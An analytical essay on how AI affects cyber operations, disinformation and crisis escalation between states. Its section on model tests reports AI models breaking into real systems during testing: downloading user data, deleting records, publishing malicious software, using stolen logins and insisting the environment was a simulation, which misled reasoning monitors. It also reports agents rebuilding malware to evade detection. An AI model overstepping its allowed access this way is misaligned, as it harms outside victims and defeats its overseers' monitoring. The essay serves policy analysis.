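Cyber espionage and cyberattacks both begin with an intrusion, but espionage only copies data, while an attack disrupts the system or corrupts its data. If engineers find foreign software on a missile command's server, the intruder may only want to read messages, or may plan to shut the server down in a war. The nuclear policy specialist James Acton warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that telling the two apart may take longer than leaders have in a crisis. Even if the engineers prove the software can only spy, the intruder could send destructive code through the same security hole until they find and close it.

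Espionage against nuclear forces can be frightening even when the victim recognises it as espionage. The stolen data might help a rival find and destroy mobile missile launchers. A government that finds an intruder in its command network also knows that at least some of its defences have failed, whereas it rarely learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

Attributing a cyber intrusion is slow, and leaders may have to act before it is finished. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that hackers had entered American military networks. They assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton sees a similar danger when several states spy on the same target. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to enter the networks that control American nuclear weapons. If American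 officials found an intruder there during a crisis with China, they might feel compelled to blame China, even if the intruder was Russian.

Some networks also serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Acton (2018) warned that this overlap, which he calls entanglement, could lead to nuclear use through miscalculation. In a conventional war, for example, Russia might attack an American early-warning network to protect its conventional missiles, and the United States could conclude that Russia was trying to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. Malicious software can also spread further than its makers intended. Separating the networks helps, but every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft, missiles or other delivery systems that can carry either kind of weapon, and these may connect the networks. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* adds that complex networks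 make inadvertent escalation more likely, and that reliance on a few central command points can give states a reason to escalate deliberately.

A government can believe its networks are under attack when they are not. The best cyberattacks are hard to detect, so finding nothing may not reassure a government that thinks its rival is very skilled. If an old communications system then breaks down, its operators may suspect sabotage, especially if they would otherwise get the blame.

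### What AI adds

AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Fortune (2025), the group manipulated the company's Claude Code tool into trying to break into about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out the attacks itself.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how quickly this use of AI spread. A group whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage used AI at every stage of operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it evaded detection. Criminals used similar methods. One criminal group that had broken into a software supplier took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers.

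More frequent break-ins make it more likely that one will happen during a crisis. Suppose unrelated hackers break into a country's military networks at random, on average once every 100 days. The chance of at least one break-in during a ten-day crisis is about 10 percent. If AI makes these break-ins five times as common, the chance rises to about 39 percent, even though neither government in the crisis is behind them.

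Investigators used to take an elaborate cyber campaign as a sign that a state was behind it, because few other groups had enough skilled people. Anthropic reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since AI lets a lone activist or a few criminals run campaigns that would recently have needed many experts.

Speed matters most when both sides automate. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, adds that an AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone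 else's control. The country it attacked might not be able to tell whether the rival government had ordered the attack.

### The break-ins during model tests

AI companies test how well their models can hack before releasing them. In a typical exercise, a model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from an invented target. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real outside systems during such tests.

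OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) describes how Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during security tests in May. Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, had unintentionally left internet access open, and the invented target had the same name as a real company. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real.

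Anthropic has described four incidents in tests that should have had no internet access. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It carried on, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public code repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. A research model stopped when it realised its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns of the same situation.

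In another case, a government was running the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took unauthorised actions online.

It is unclear how many victims were in a different country from the company or agency whose model entered their systems. Hugging Face is based in New York and has French founders. Neither Sabin's account of the Google cases nor Anthropic's summary of its own cases gives the victims' countries. Programmers worldwide use the collection where Mythos 5 published its software, so the 15 systems could have been almost anywhere. There is no public evidence that any of these models entered a Chinese or Russian government system.

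### How a government could read such an intrusion

If, during a crisis over Taiwan, one of these models had broken into a Chinese shipping company that also carried fuel for the Chinese navy, the intrusion could have looked deliberate. The company's engineers would have seen an intruder copying data, which looks like spying, and deleting records, which looks like an attack. They might have traced the intruder to a firm that tests models for American AI companies, some of which also supply the US military. Chinese officials would then have had reason to dismiss the true explanation, a badly configured test, as a cover story.

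The crisis would make the innocent explanation harder to believe. Suppose Chinese investigators think this evidence is nine times as likely if the US government ordered the intrusion as if it did not. In an ordinary month, they might start by putting the chance that it did at 2 percent, and the evidence would raise that to about 16 percent. During the crisis, they might start at 20 percent, and the same evidence would raise that to 69 percent.

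If Chinese officials asked what had happened, American officials might not know. Anthropic did not discover its earliest incident, from January 2026, until August. Irregular told the AI companies about its problems in late July, more than two months after Gemini's break-ins. The models in Anthropic's cases worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, so a model could still be inside the shipping company's network while American officials truthfully denied knowing about it.

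The first explanation of an attack by an AI model might also be wrong. In July Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their statements. If Washington had passed the first account to Beijing during a crisis and then corrected it, Beijing could have concluded that the first account was a lie.

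A victim of the British test might instead have correctly traced the intrusion to a government agency but wrongly concluded that the government had ordered it.

Several factors reduce this danger. Anthropic's models did not try to hide their actions and kept to their assigned exercises, which is unlike a careful military operation. The models also ran without the safeguards of released versions. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. A serious misunderstanding would require a break-in at a sensitive organisation during a tense period. No government is publicly known to have treated the 2026 break-ins as an attack by another state.

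### The Iran-linked case and other military uses

Anthropic also found and banned an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to collect public data on US naval forces in the region and turn it into "targeting handbooks". These included the names of American personnel, identifiers broadcast by ships and aircraft, tools for searching commercial satellite images and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. The user also had Claude list known weaknesses in shipboard equipment. Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, notes that the company did not identify the user or say which ships and bases were involved.

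It is unclear whether Iran used the material in any military operation, according to IANS's *Iran-linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). Iran also had other sources. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 9, 2026* (2026) reports that US officials said in March that Russia had given Iran the locations of American warships. In May, the United States sanctioned several Chinese entities for supplying satellite images of US facilities. Iran was already attacking US naval forces, so the handbooks probably did little to escalate the conflict. If American officials had found such handbooks before a war, however, they might have thought an attack was coming.

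According to Anthropic, a defence researcher linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for jamming and suppressing an enemy's air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. The software could have been for a study, an exercise or a real attack plan. AI companies can now see some of a rival state's military work as it happens, but only in fragments. An American analyst who receives such a fragment during a crisis may assume it is part of an attack plan.

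### The cryptography findings

AI can also make a government fear intrusions it cannot detect. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while separately testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027.

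The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected methods or published how the models found the weaknesses. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two earlier discoveries, neither of which affected systems in use.

The first public warning, which US agencies gave on 2 December, was confusing. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). But in a joint notice the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026)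 reports that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the agency can now read some of their messages, without knowing which, and finding no intruder in their networks would not reassure them. If the NSA did have this advantage, much of it would disappear as other countries changed their encryption, so Washington would have a reason to use it soon.

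There is no public evidence that the weaknesses affect Chinese military networks. The American warning also helps other countries, because anyone can adopt the post-quantum standards. The danger comes from not knowing what the other side can read, particularly if a government already fears for its nuclear command system.

### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to military retaliation

States have suffered serious cyberattacks without going to war over them. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The United States and its allies responded by publicly blaming Russia and imposing sanctions. Iran did not respond to the Stuxnet cyberattack with military force. A rare exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were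 already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

Public attitudes may be part of the reason. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less likely to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical one, even when they thought the two were about equally serious. The result suggests that people treat cyberattacks as a separate, lower category of force, though leaders in a real crisis might judge differently.

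Most cyberattacks also do limited damage, which the victim can usually repair. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, by Erica and Shawn Lonergan, offers two further explanations. Secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down and let them avoid a public confrontation. Cyber operations are also valuable for spying, so a state that has got into a rival's network may not want to reveal itself by attacking. The Lonergans make an exception for threats to nuclear command networks, where they think inadvertent escalation is possible, a danger that also concerns Acton.

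### Whether AI weakens these restraints

Limited damage still seems a sound explanation for why cyber operations rarely escalate. The intrusions Anthropic reported were mostly for theft and surveillance, and were far less destructive than a missile strike. But AI could let a state disrupt many hospitals or power companies at once, and the total damage might be too large for a government to ignore.

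AI could make cyberattacks easier or harder to deny. After the 2026 break-ins, a government could plausibly blame an attack on a malfunctioning agent, which would give both sides an excuse to step back but would also give an attacker a convenient lie. But AI companies now publish reports on state hackers, which makes it harder for a victim to keep quiet about an attack. Speed is the greatest threat to the breathing room that the Lonergans describe, because automated systems could exchange several attacks before any official has a chance to calm down.

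AI probably does most to weaken the explanation that states hold back from cyberattacks to preserve their access for spying. Suppose a state values its access to a rival's network at 30 as a source of intelligence, and could gain 20 by attacking through it. If the attack would end the access for good, the state does better to keep spying. If AI gives it a 60 percent chance of getting back in afterwards, the expected loss falls to 12, which is less than the gain, so the attack becomes worthwhile.

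The strongest reason to doubt that the peaceful record of cyber operations will carry over to autonomous attacks is that governments chose most of those operations and probably avoided the ones most likely to start a war. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions would choose its targets without that caution.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes wargames in which the main danger was that overconfidence in a cyber weapon would encourage more aggressive attacks on a rival's nuclear forces. A lesser danger was that a state worried about its own weaknesses would automate its forces or let lower-ranking commanders decide when to launch. AI could produce overconfidence if a model's output convinced leaders that they had a way to disable a rival's command network. They could not safely test the method, and Acton expects even a successful attack to disrupt command only temporarily, because nuclear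 states have several command systems.

### Defence and attribution

AI also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Technology companies argued this in a joint letter in August 2026, though they also expected attacks to become more frequent and complicated in the coming months. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

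Better defence that repairs or isolates a state's own computers should reduce miscalculation, because the state then has fewer intrusions to misread. But defensive AI that enters a rival's network to stop an attack can start the kind of exchange that Jiang describes.

Monitoring can stop some agents before they do harm. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviours seen in the break-ins. But separate monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulation, which led the monitors to treat it as one too.

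AI companies have evidence for attributing cyberattacks that investigators used to lack. When hackers use a company's model, the company can see their instructions and sometimes their habits and language. After an accident, the company can also examine a full record of what the model did. Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 incident and gave METR, an independent testing organisation, wide access to investigate all four incidents. Such evidence is more convincing than a simple denial, though a hostile government might still suspect that someone had altered it.

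Attackers can avoid this scrutiny by running a model on their own computers. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario was already using one alongside Claude. Careless hackers and accidents at major companies may therefore become easier to trace, while the most capable states remain hard to identify.

Some protective measures do not need AI. Acton suggests that armed forces consider no longer tracking their own mobile nuclear launchers once these have dispersed, which would leave no record of their locations for hackers to steal. The US Navy already does something similar with its missile submarines, as only the crew knows a submarine's position on patrol.

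## AI in information warfare

Information warfare targets what people believe, unlike cyber operations, which target computers. States have long spread false stories about their enemies, but AI lets one person produce hundreds of comments in a language they can't speak, or a realistic video of a general admitting defeat. Such a video is a deepfake, a term for any video, image or recording made or altered with AI to look or sound real.

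False content can lead to escalation by deceiving officials, or by angering the public so much that leaders find it hard to back down. It can also make people doubt true information, so that they dismiss a real warning or denial.

### Deceiving officials

A forgery deceives a government into escalating only if an official sees it, believes it and acts before anyone exposes it. Analysts can prevent this by tracing where the forgery first appeared or comparing it with satellite images. The state accused in the forgery can also deny it.

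False information can mislead leaders even without AI. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister believed a fake news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel replied that the story was false, and the exchange did not escalate.

In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and caused a brief dip in the US stock market, according to CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that officials quickly confirmed that nothing had happened. The Pentagon stands beside a busy motorway, so people nearby could see that there had been no explosion. A fake image of an attack on a remote border post or a ship at sea would be harder to disprove.

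Forgers can also imitate a leader giving orders. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) describes a March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender their weapons. Zelensky rejected it in his own video the same day, and the army kept fighting. Researchers at Brookings list false orders among the military uses of deepfakes, but expect such tactics to fail often.

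False content may also reach officials through chatbots. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that mainstream news outlets hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested subjects and repeated false or disputed claims from Kremlin-aligned websites in about 70 percent of them. An intelligence analyst who relied on such an answer could put Russian propaganda into a report without visiting the website it came from. The researchers deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

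### Angering the public

Escalation through public anger takes more steps. Many people have to see the false content, believe it, and become angry enough to support retaliation, and leaders have to fear the political consequences of refusing.

The effect of a fake video on public opinion shrinks because only some voters see it and only some of those believe it. Suppose 30 percent of voters see a video of a fabricated massacre, 40 percent of those believe it, and believing it raises their support for retaliation by 10 percentage points. Support across the whole electorate then rises by only 1.2 points.

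However, leaders may overestimate the change. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, James Johnson warns that a leader might treat social media as an accurate measure of public feeling. Since angry people tend to post more, that leader could believe the whole country wanted war.

A government can interrupt escalation by publishing evidence quickly and by not promising retaliation until it has checked the facts. Leaders find it humiliating to break a public promise, even one they made after watching a forged video.

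Morse and Pratt (2025) argue in *Information Disorder and Global Politics* that false content may also weaken an advantage that democracies are thought to have in a crisis. A democratic leader's threat is credible partly because voters would punish a bluff, but voters can do this only if they know what their leader has done.

### The India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and launched missile strikes on 7 May. Pakistan retaliated, and fighting continued until a ceasefire on 10 May.

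*Missiles and misinformation* (ISD, 2025) and *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) record how widely false posts spread on the social network X. ISD is a London research organisation that studies disinformation.

| What the post claimed to show | What it was | Views of one post |
|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins | AI-generated image | 9.6 million |
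| The destruction of Karachi's port | Footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million |
| Pakistan's military response | Montage with a video game clip, from a Pakistani government account | 2.4 million |
| Pakistan's army spokesman admitting the loss of two jets | AI-altered video | 0.8 million |

Khan and colleagues found that old or unrelated footage was the most common kind of false content. Of the 437 X posts they examined, only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction that other users write.

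The deepfake of the army spokesman deceived journalists. Indian outlets published stories based on it and then deleted them, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*. A Pakistani digital rights campaigner quoted by RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, said the lip movements were nearly perfect and only the dialect and some pronunciations gave the video away.

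Officials spread false claims too. Pakistan's state news agency reported that Indian missiles had landed in the Indian city of Amritsar, according to the Indian outlet Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025). An Indian minister shared a false report of an Indian naval attack on Karachi, illustrated with a photograph of a 2023 drill. At least ten Indian news channels also reported that India had attacked the port. These reports don't show that the story deceived India's government, which could check with its navy.

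Khan and colleagues write that the disinformation contributed to real escalation, but their evidence concerns what people posted and how many others saw it. The order of events suggests that the disinformation played a smaller role. India had begun its strikes before most of it appeared, and the two sides reached a ceasefire while it was still spreading.

Many of the fakes showed victories. People who think their side is winning may see a ceasefire as surrender, which would make it harder for leaders to stop fighting. But an imaginary victory can also make stopping easier, because a leader can tell voters that the army has done its job.

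James Johnson writes that disinformation after a 2019 terrorist attack in Kashmir inflamed Indian opinion and led to military retaliation against Pakistan. But the attack killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, which could explain the anger without any disinformation.

### Experiments on fabricated media

*Let's Get Reel* (2026), the experiment closest to the question, presented a foreign-policy scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone, or a short text. The video changed people's policy preferences no more than the long text did, and slightly less than the text with images. All three longer versions had more effect than the short one, so detail seems to matter more than video.

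That experiment measured reactions to a scenario and did not test whether a forgery could pass as news. *Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarises research on deception in a representative sample of 5,750 Americans. Deepfakes of public officials deceived people, but no more often than false headlines or audio did.

Fake videos may damage reputations more than fake text. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the harm. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which viewers thought less of a politician even when they suspected the video was fake, but their wider political beliefs did not change. For example, Americans who watched a fake video of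 Nancy Pelosi did not come to support the 2021 Capitol riot.

A fake video of a foreign president laughing at dead soldiers might therefore make people dislike that president without making them want a war. None of these experiments showed people a fabricated attack as real news and asked whether their government should retaliate. To have a four in five chance of detecting a rise in support for retaliation from 50 to 55 percent, researchers would need about 1,600 people who saw the forgery and another 1,600 who did not. They would also have to tell participants the truth immediately afterwards, so they could not measure how anger builds over several days.

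### Making true signals doubtful

Forgeries can do harm even if nobody believes them. Once people know that any video may be fake, they can dismiss a genuine one that they would rather not believe. They may then ignore a real warning or denial and act on a false belief. Telling people about deepfakes can worsen this, because it makes them doubt real videos without helping them recognise fake ones.

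Governments can reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand how to prove that a message is genuine, or by letting independent observers confirm its contents.

During the 2026 Iran war, people had good reason to doubt the videos they saw. It may have been the first war in which generative AI played a key role in information warfare, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*. *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), by FDD, an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, describes AI-generated scenes of smoke pouring from a tower block in Bahrain and rockets hitting Tel Aviv. FDD attributes most such videos to networks linked to Iran's government. The White House also posted AI-generated videos, some combining footage of air strikes with popular video effects, according to Global Times' *GT investigates* (2026).

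Other images showed real events but had been altered with AI (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026, *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*). These are harder to deal with than pure inventions, because a fact-checker who exposes the alteration may lead people to think the event never happened.

After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opponents of the Iranian government living abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was real, as Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*. They also describe how people in Tehran struggled to tell whether Israeli evacuation warnings were real during the June 2025 fighting, when fake emergency alerts were circulating and an internet blackout made it harder to check.

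*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people reacted to real deepfakes in Sudan's civil war and to content they wrongly took for deepfakes. It attributes these reactions mainly to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's side and doubt evidence that does not, although social media comments are a weak guide to what people believe.

Doubt about a genuine video may have contributed to an attempted coup. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon tried to seize power a week after President Ali Bongo gave a televised speech that some opponents called a deepfake. *Face Deepfakes* links the coup attempt to the video. But Bongo was recovering from a stroke, so the soldiers had reason to question his health even if they thought the speech was real.

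These cases concern civilians, activists and soldiers within one country. There is no public evidence that a government has attacked a rival because it mistook a genuine message for a deepfake. Governments can also disbelieve true warnings when AI is not involved, as Germany did when it dismissed Russia's warning in 1914.

### The operations OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

Influence operations are organised attempts to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shut down two that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Derek Johnson, 2026) gives details of both.

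The Russian group ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, headed by an invented woman called Mia Clark. The group mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, for example by spreading fake audio of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released another fake recording, in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

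The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, many about the war with the United States, in about a dozen outlets. Readers seldom commented on or shared the articles.

OpenAI rates such operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread beyond their original audience. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, while most get a 1 or 2. A 6 is for operations that lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. Bolivia's denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but there is no evidence that the rumour changed the country's policy towards another state.

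The operators may also exaggerate their success in their reports. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the groups used ChatGPT to write internal reports describing news outlets picking up their stories. OpenAI found that stories planted in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

AI also produced less of the institute's material than the headlines suggest. Local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians produced much of it, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

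### The sceptical case

Forgers often don't need AI. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler note in *Beyond Credibility* that deepfakes get most of the attention but are less common than other kinds of misleading video. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran'* (2026) shows that a video circulated in October 2026 as footage of American strikes on Iran included old clips from Lebanon and Gaza alongside fakes.

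Most campaigns also reach few people. A Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News ran a brand named Newstop Africa, whose main X account had 172 followers in August 2025. None of the account's posts got more than four retweets, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reports that a China-linked campaign against American data centres received the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale. A deepfake of Hong Kong activists stayed mostly among supporters of Beijing, according to The Strategist's *Tailored psychological warfare*.

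A campaign's wide reach does not prove that it influenced people. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, expects AI to increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but it remains an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion. Morse and Pratt cite several studies in which fake news had little or no effect on political opinions.

Leaders also have diplomats, satellites and spies, so they rarely depend on a viral video. But officials engage in motivated reasoning too, as Morse and Pratt point out, and may choose the source that confirms their suspicions.

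In May 2017 hackers posted invented quotations from Qatar's ruler on the website of the country's state news agency. Qatar denied them, but Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others cut off relations within two weeks. American intelligence officials reportedly concluded that the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If those officials were right, at least one of the governments that cut off relations knew the quotations were false and used them as a pretext.

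The sceptics are probably right about most campaigns, but average results are weak evidence about the rare forgery that appears at the worst moment of a crisis.

### When time is short and officials are silent

In January 2018 people in Hawaii received a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile. The US military knew within minutes that there was no missile, but residents waited 38 minutes for a second alert to correct the first. James Johnson suggests that North Korea could cause similar confusion deliberately with fake nuclear alerts or evacuation orders. American leaders could check such a forgery against their own warning sensors, so it would be more dangerous if a cyberattack or a technical fault had disabled those sensors.

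Corrections on social media are often even slower. X users took more than 20 hours to add a note to the Pakistani government's video game clip, according to ISD. Governments also keep quiet for military reasons. India did not confirm that it had lost fighter jets until June, almost a month after the fighting began.

A frightened leader may take a rival's silence as a sign of guilt. Suppose a video appears to show the rival's troops killing border guards, and the leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance it is real. The rival does not reply for an hour. If guilty governments stay silent 80 percent of the time and innocent ones only 10 percent, the silence raises the chance to about 67 percent. But in a crisis, when officials are busy and afraid of revealing military secrets, innocent governments might stay silent 60 percent of the time. In that case, the silence should raise the chance to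 only 25 percent.

James Johnson also worries about a third party that spreads false reports of a missile launch or a nuclear explosion to provoke two rivals. Each government could truthfully deny responsibility and still suspect the other of lying. He acknowledges that nobody has tested how such techniques would work in a nuclear crisis.

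## Low trust and withheld information

Whether a government believes a false report, or a false alarm from its own sensors, depends partly on what it already thought of its rival and what the rival has told it. The United States and China distrust each other on AI, and each keeps much of what it knows secret, often for understandable reasons.

### How mistrust turns a warning into an alarm

Suppose a warning system flags 90 percent of real attacks but also 5 percent of harmless events, such as exercises. A government on fairly good terms with its rival thinks that 1 event in 100 is an attack. Out of 1,000 events, the government expects 10 attacks and 990 harmless events. The system will flag 9 of the attacks and about 50 of the harmless events. Only 9 of the 59 warnings are real, so a warning raises the government's estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 percent to about 15 percent.

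A government that expects the worst might think 1 event in 5 is an attack. It expects 180 correct warnings and 40 false ones, so a warning raises its estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 percent to about 82 percent.

Both governments have the same equipment and reason correctly from what they believe, yet the suspicious one was more worried before the warning than the trusting one is after it. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also gave a warning, the trusting government's estimate would rise to about 77 percent, still slightly below the suspicious government's estimate after one warning.

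The same technical error is therefore more dangerous between states that expect the worst of each other. If attacks really make up 1 percent of events, the suspicious government will still treat about 50 harmless events in every 1,000 as probable attacks. It may put its forces on alert each time, and a rival that sees the alert has a new reason for suspicion.

Trust can also be misplaced. In June 1941 Stalin dismissed accurate warnings that Germany was about to invade. A government is safest when it has accurate expectations of its rival, which are hard to form when the rival hides so much.

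### What rivals conceal, and why

| What a state may conceal | Why it might do so | What a rival might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| What its best models can do | Competitors could copy them | A decisive breakthrough is close |
| Failures of its AI systems | An enemy could exploit a known fault | An accident was deliberate |
| Military uses of AI | An enemy could prepare for them or attack them | Civilian projects are secretly military |
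| When a person must approve an attack | Doubt may deter an enemy | A leader ordered something that a machine did alone |

Commercial secrecy explains much of the first row. AI companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to slow down together but cannot see each other's newest abilities until some time after they appear. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its competitor responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Governments can spy on each other's companies, which should shorten the delay, but Kreps points out that much of the progress lies in data, private code and companies' own computers, which outsiders can't count as they count missiles.

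States also hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Admiralty could tolerate the shortage only while other countries did not know about it. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspections might have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so. An army whose targeting software often fails has a similar reason to hide the failures.

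A government that described where it trains its models and how it protects them might reassure a rival about its intentions, but it might also show the rival what to attack.

Finally, states can gain by bluffing. Karl Mueller mentions that a government could make a threat of retaliation more believable by automating it, as in Herman Kahn's imagined doomsday machine. A state might therefore want its enemies to suspect that nobody could stop its retaliation, even if its officers could. Mueller adds that an opponent who knows exactly where a red line is also knows how close it can safely come, so governments have reason to keep their thresholds vague. But this vagueness makes accidents harder to recognize. If a drone fires on a ship and the victim doesn't know whether the drone needed a person's approval, it can't tell whether the attack was ordered or the drone malfunctioned.

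### The transparency–security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states seldom agree to inspections, which seem an obvious answer to this secrecy. Both sides would save money by limiting their arms. Each fears that the other will cheat, but inspectors with enough access could detect cheating quickly, so in principle the two sides would not need to trust each other.

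Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that a visit to check that a base contains no banned weapons may also show inspectors how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would be better off using what it learned to attack.

In a simplified version of their model, a state gains 30 if it arms secretly and gets away with it, and loses 20 if its rival catches it. It will keep the agreement only if the chance of being caught is at least 60 percent. The rival values the agreement at 60 and an attack at 30, but each ten percentage points of detection chance also gives it information that adds 4 to the value of an attack. The rival will keep the agreement only if the chance of detection is no higher than 75 percent, so any chance between 60 and 75 percent suits both sides. If inspectors see more sensitive information,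 so that each ten points adds 6, the upper limit falls to 50 percent and no chance of detection suits both sides.

In the model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal only cheating, however tempting it is to cheat. States need inspections because they mistrust each other, but inspections become unacceptable when they would also expose other secrets nearby.

Iraq shows how badly a rival can misread the resulting secrecy. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Senior American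 officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

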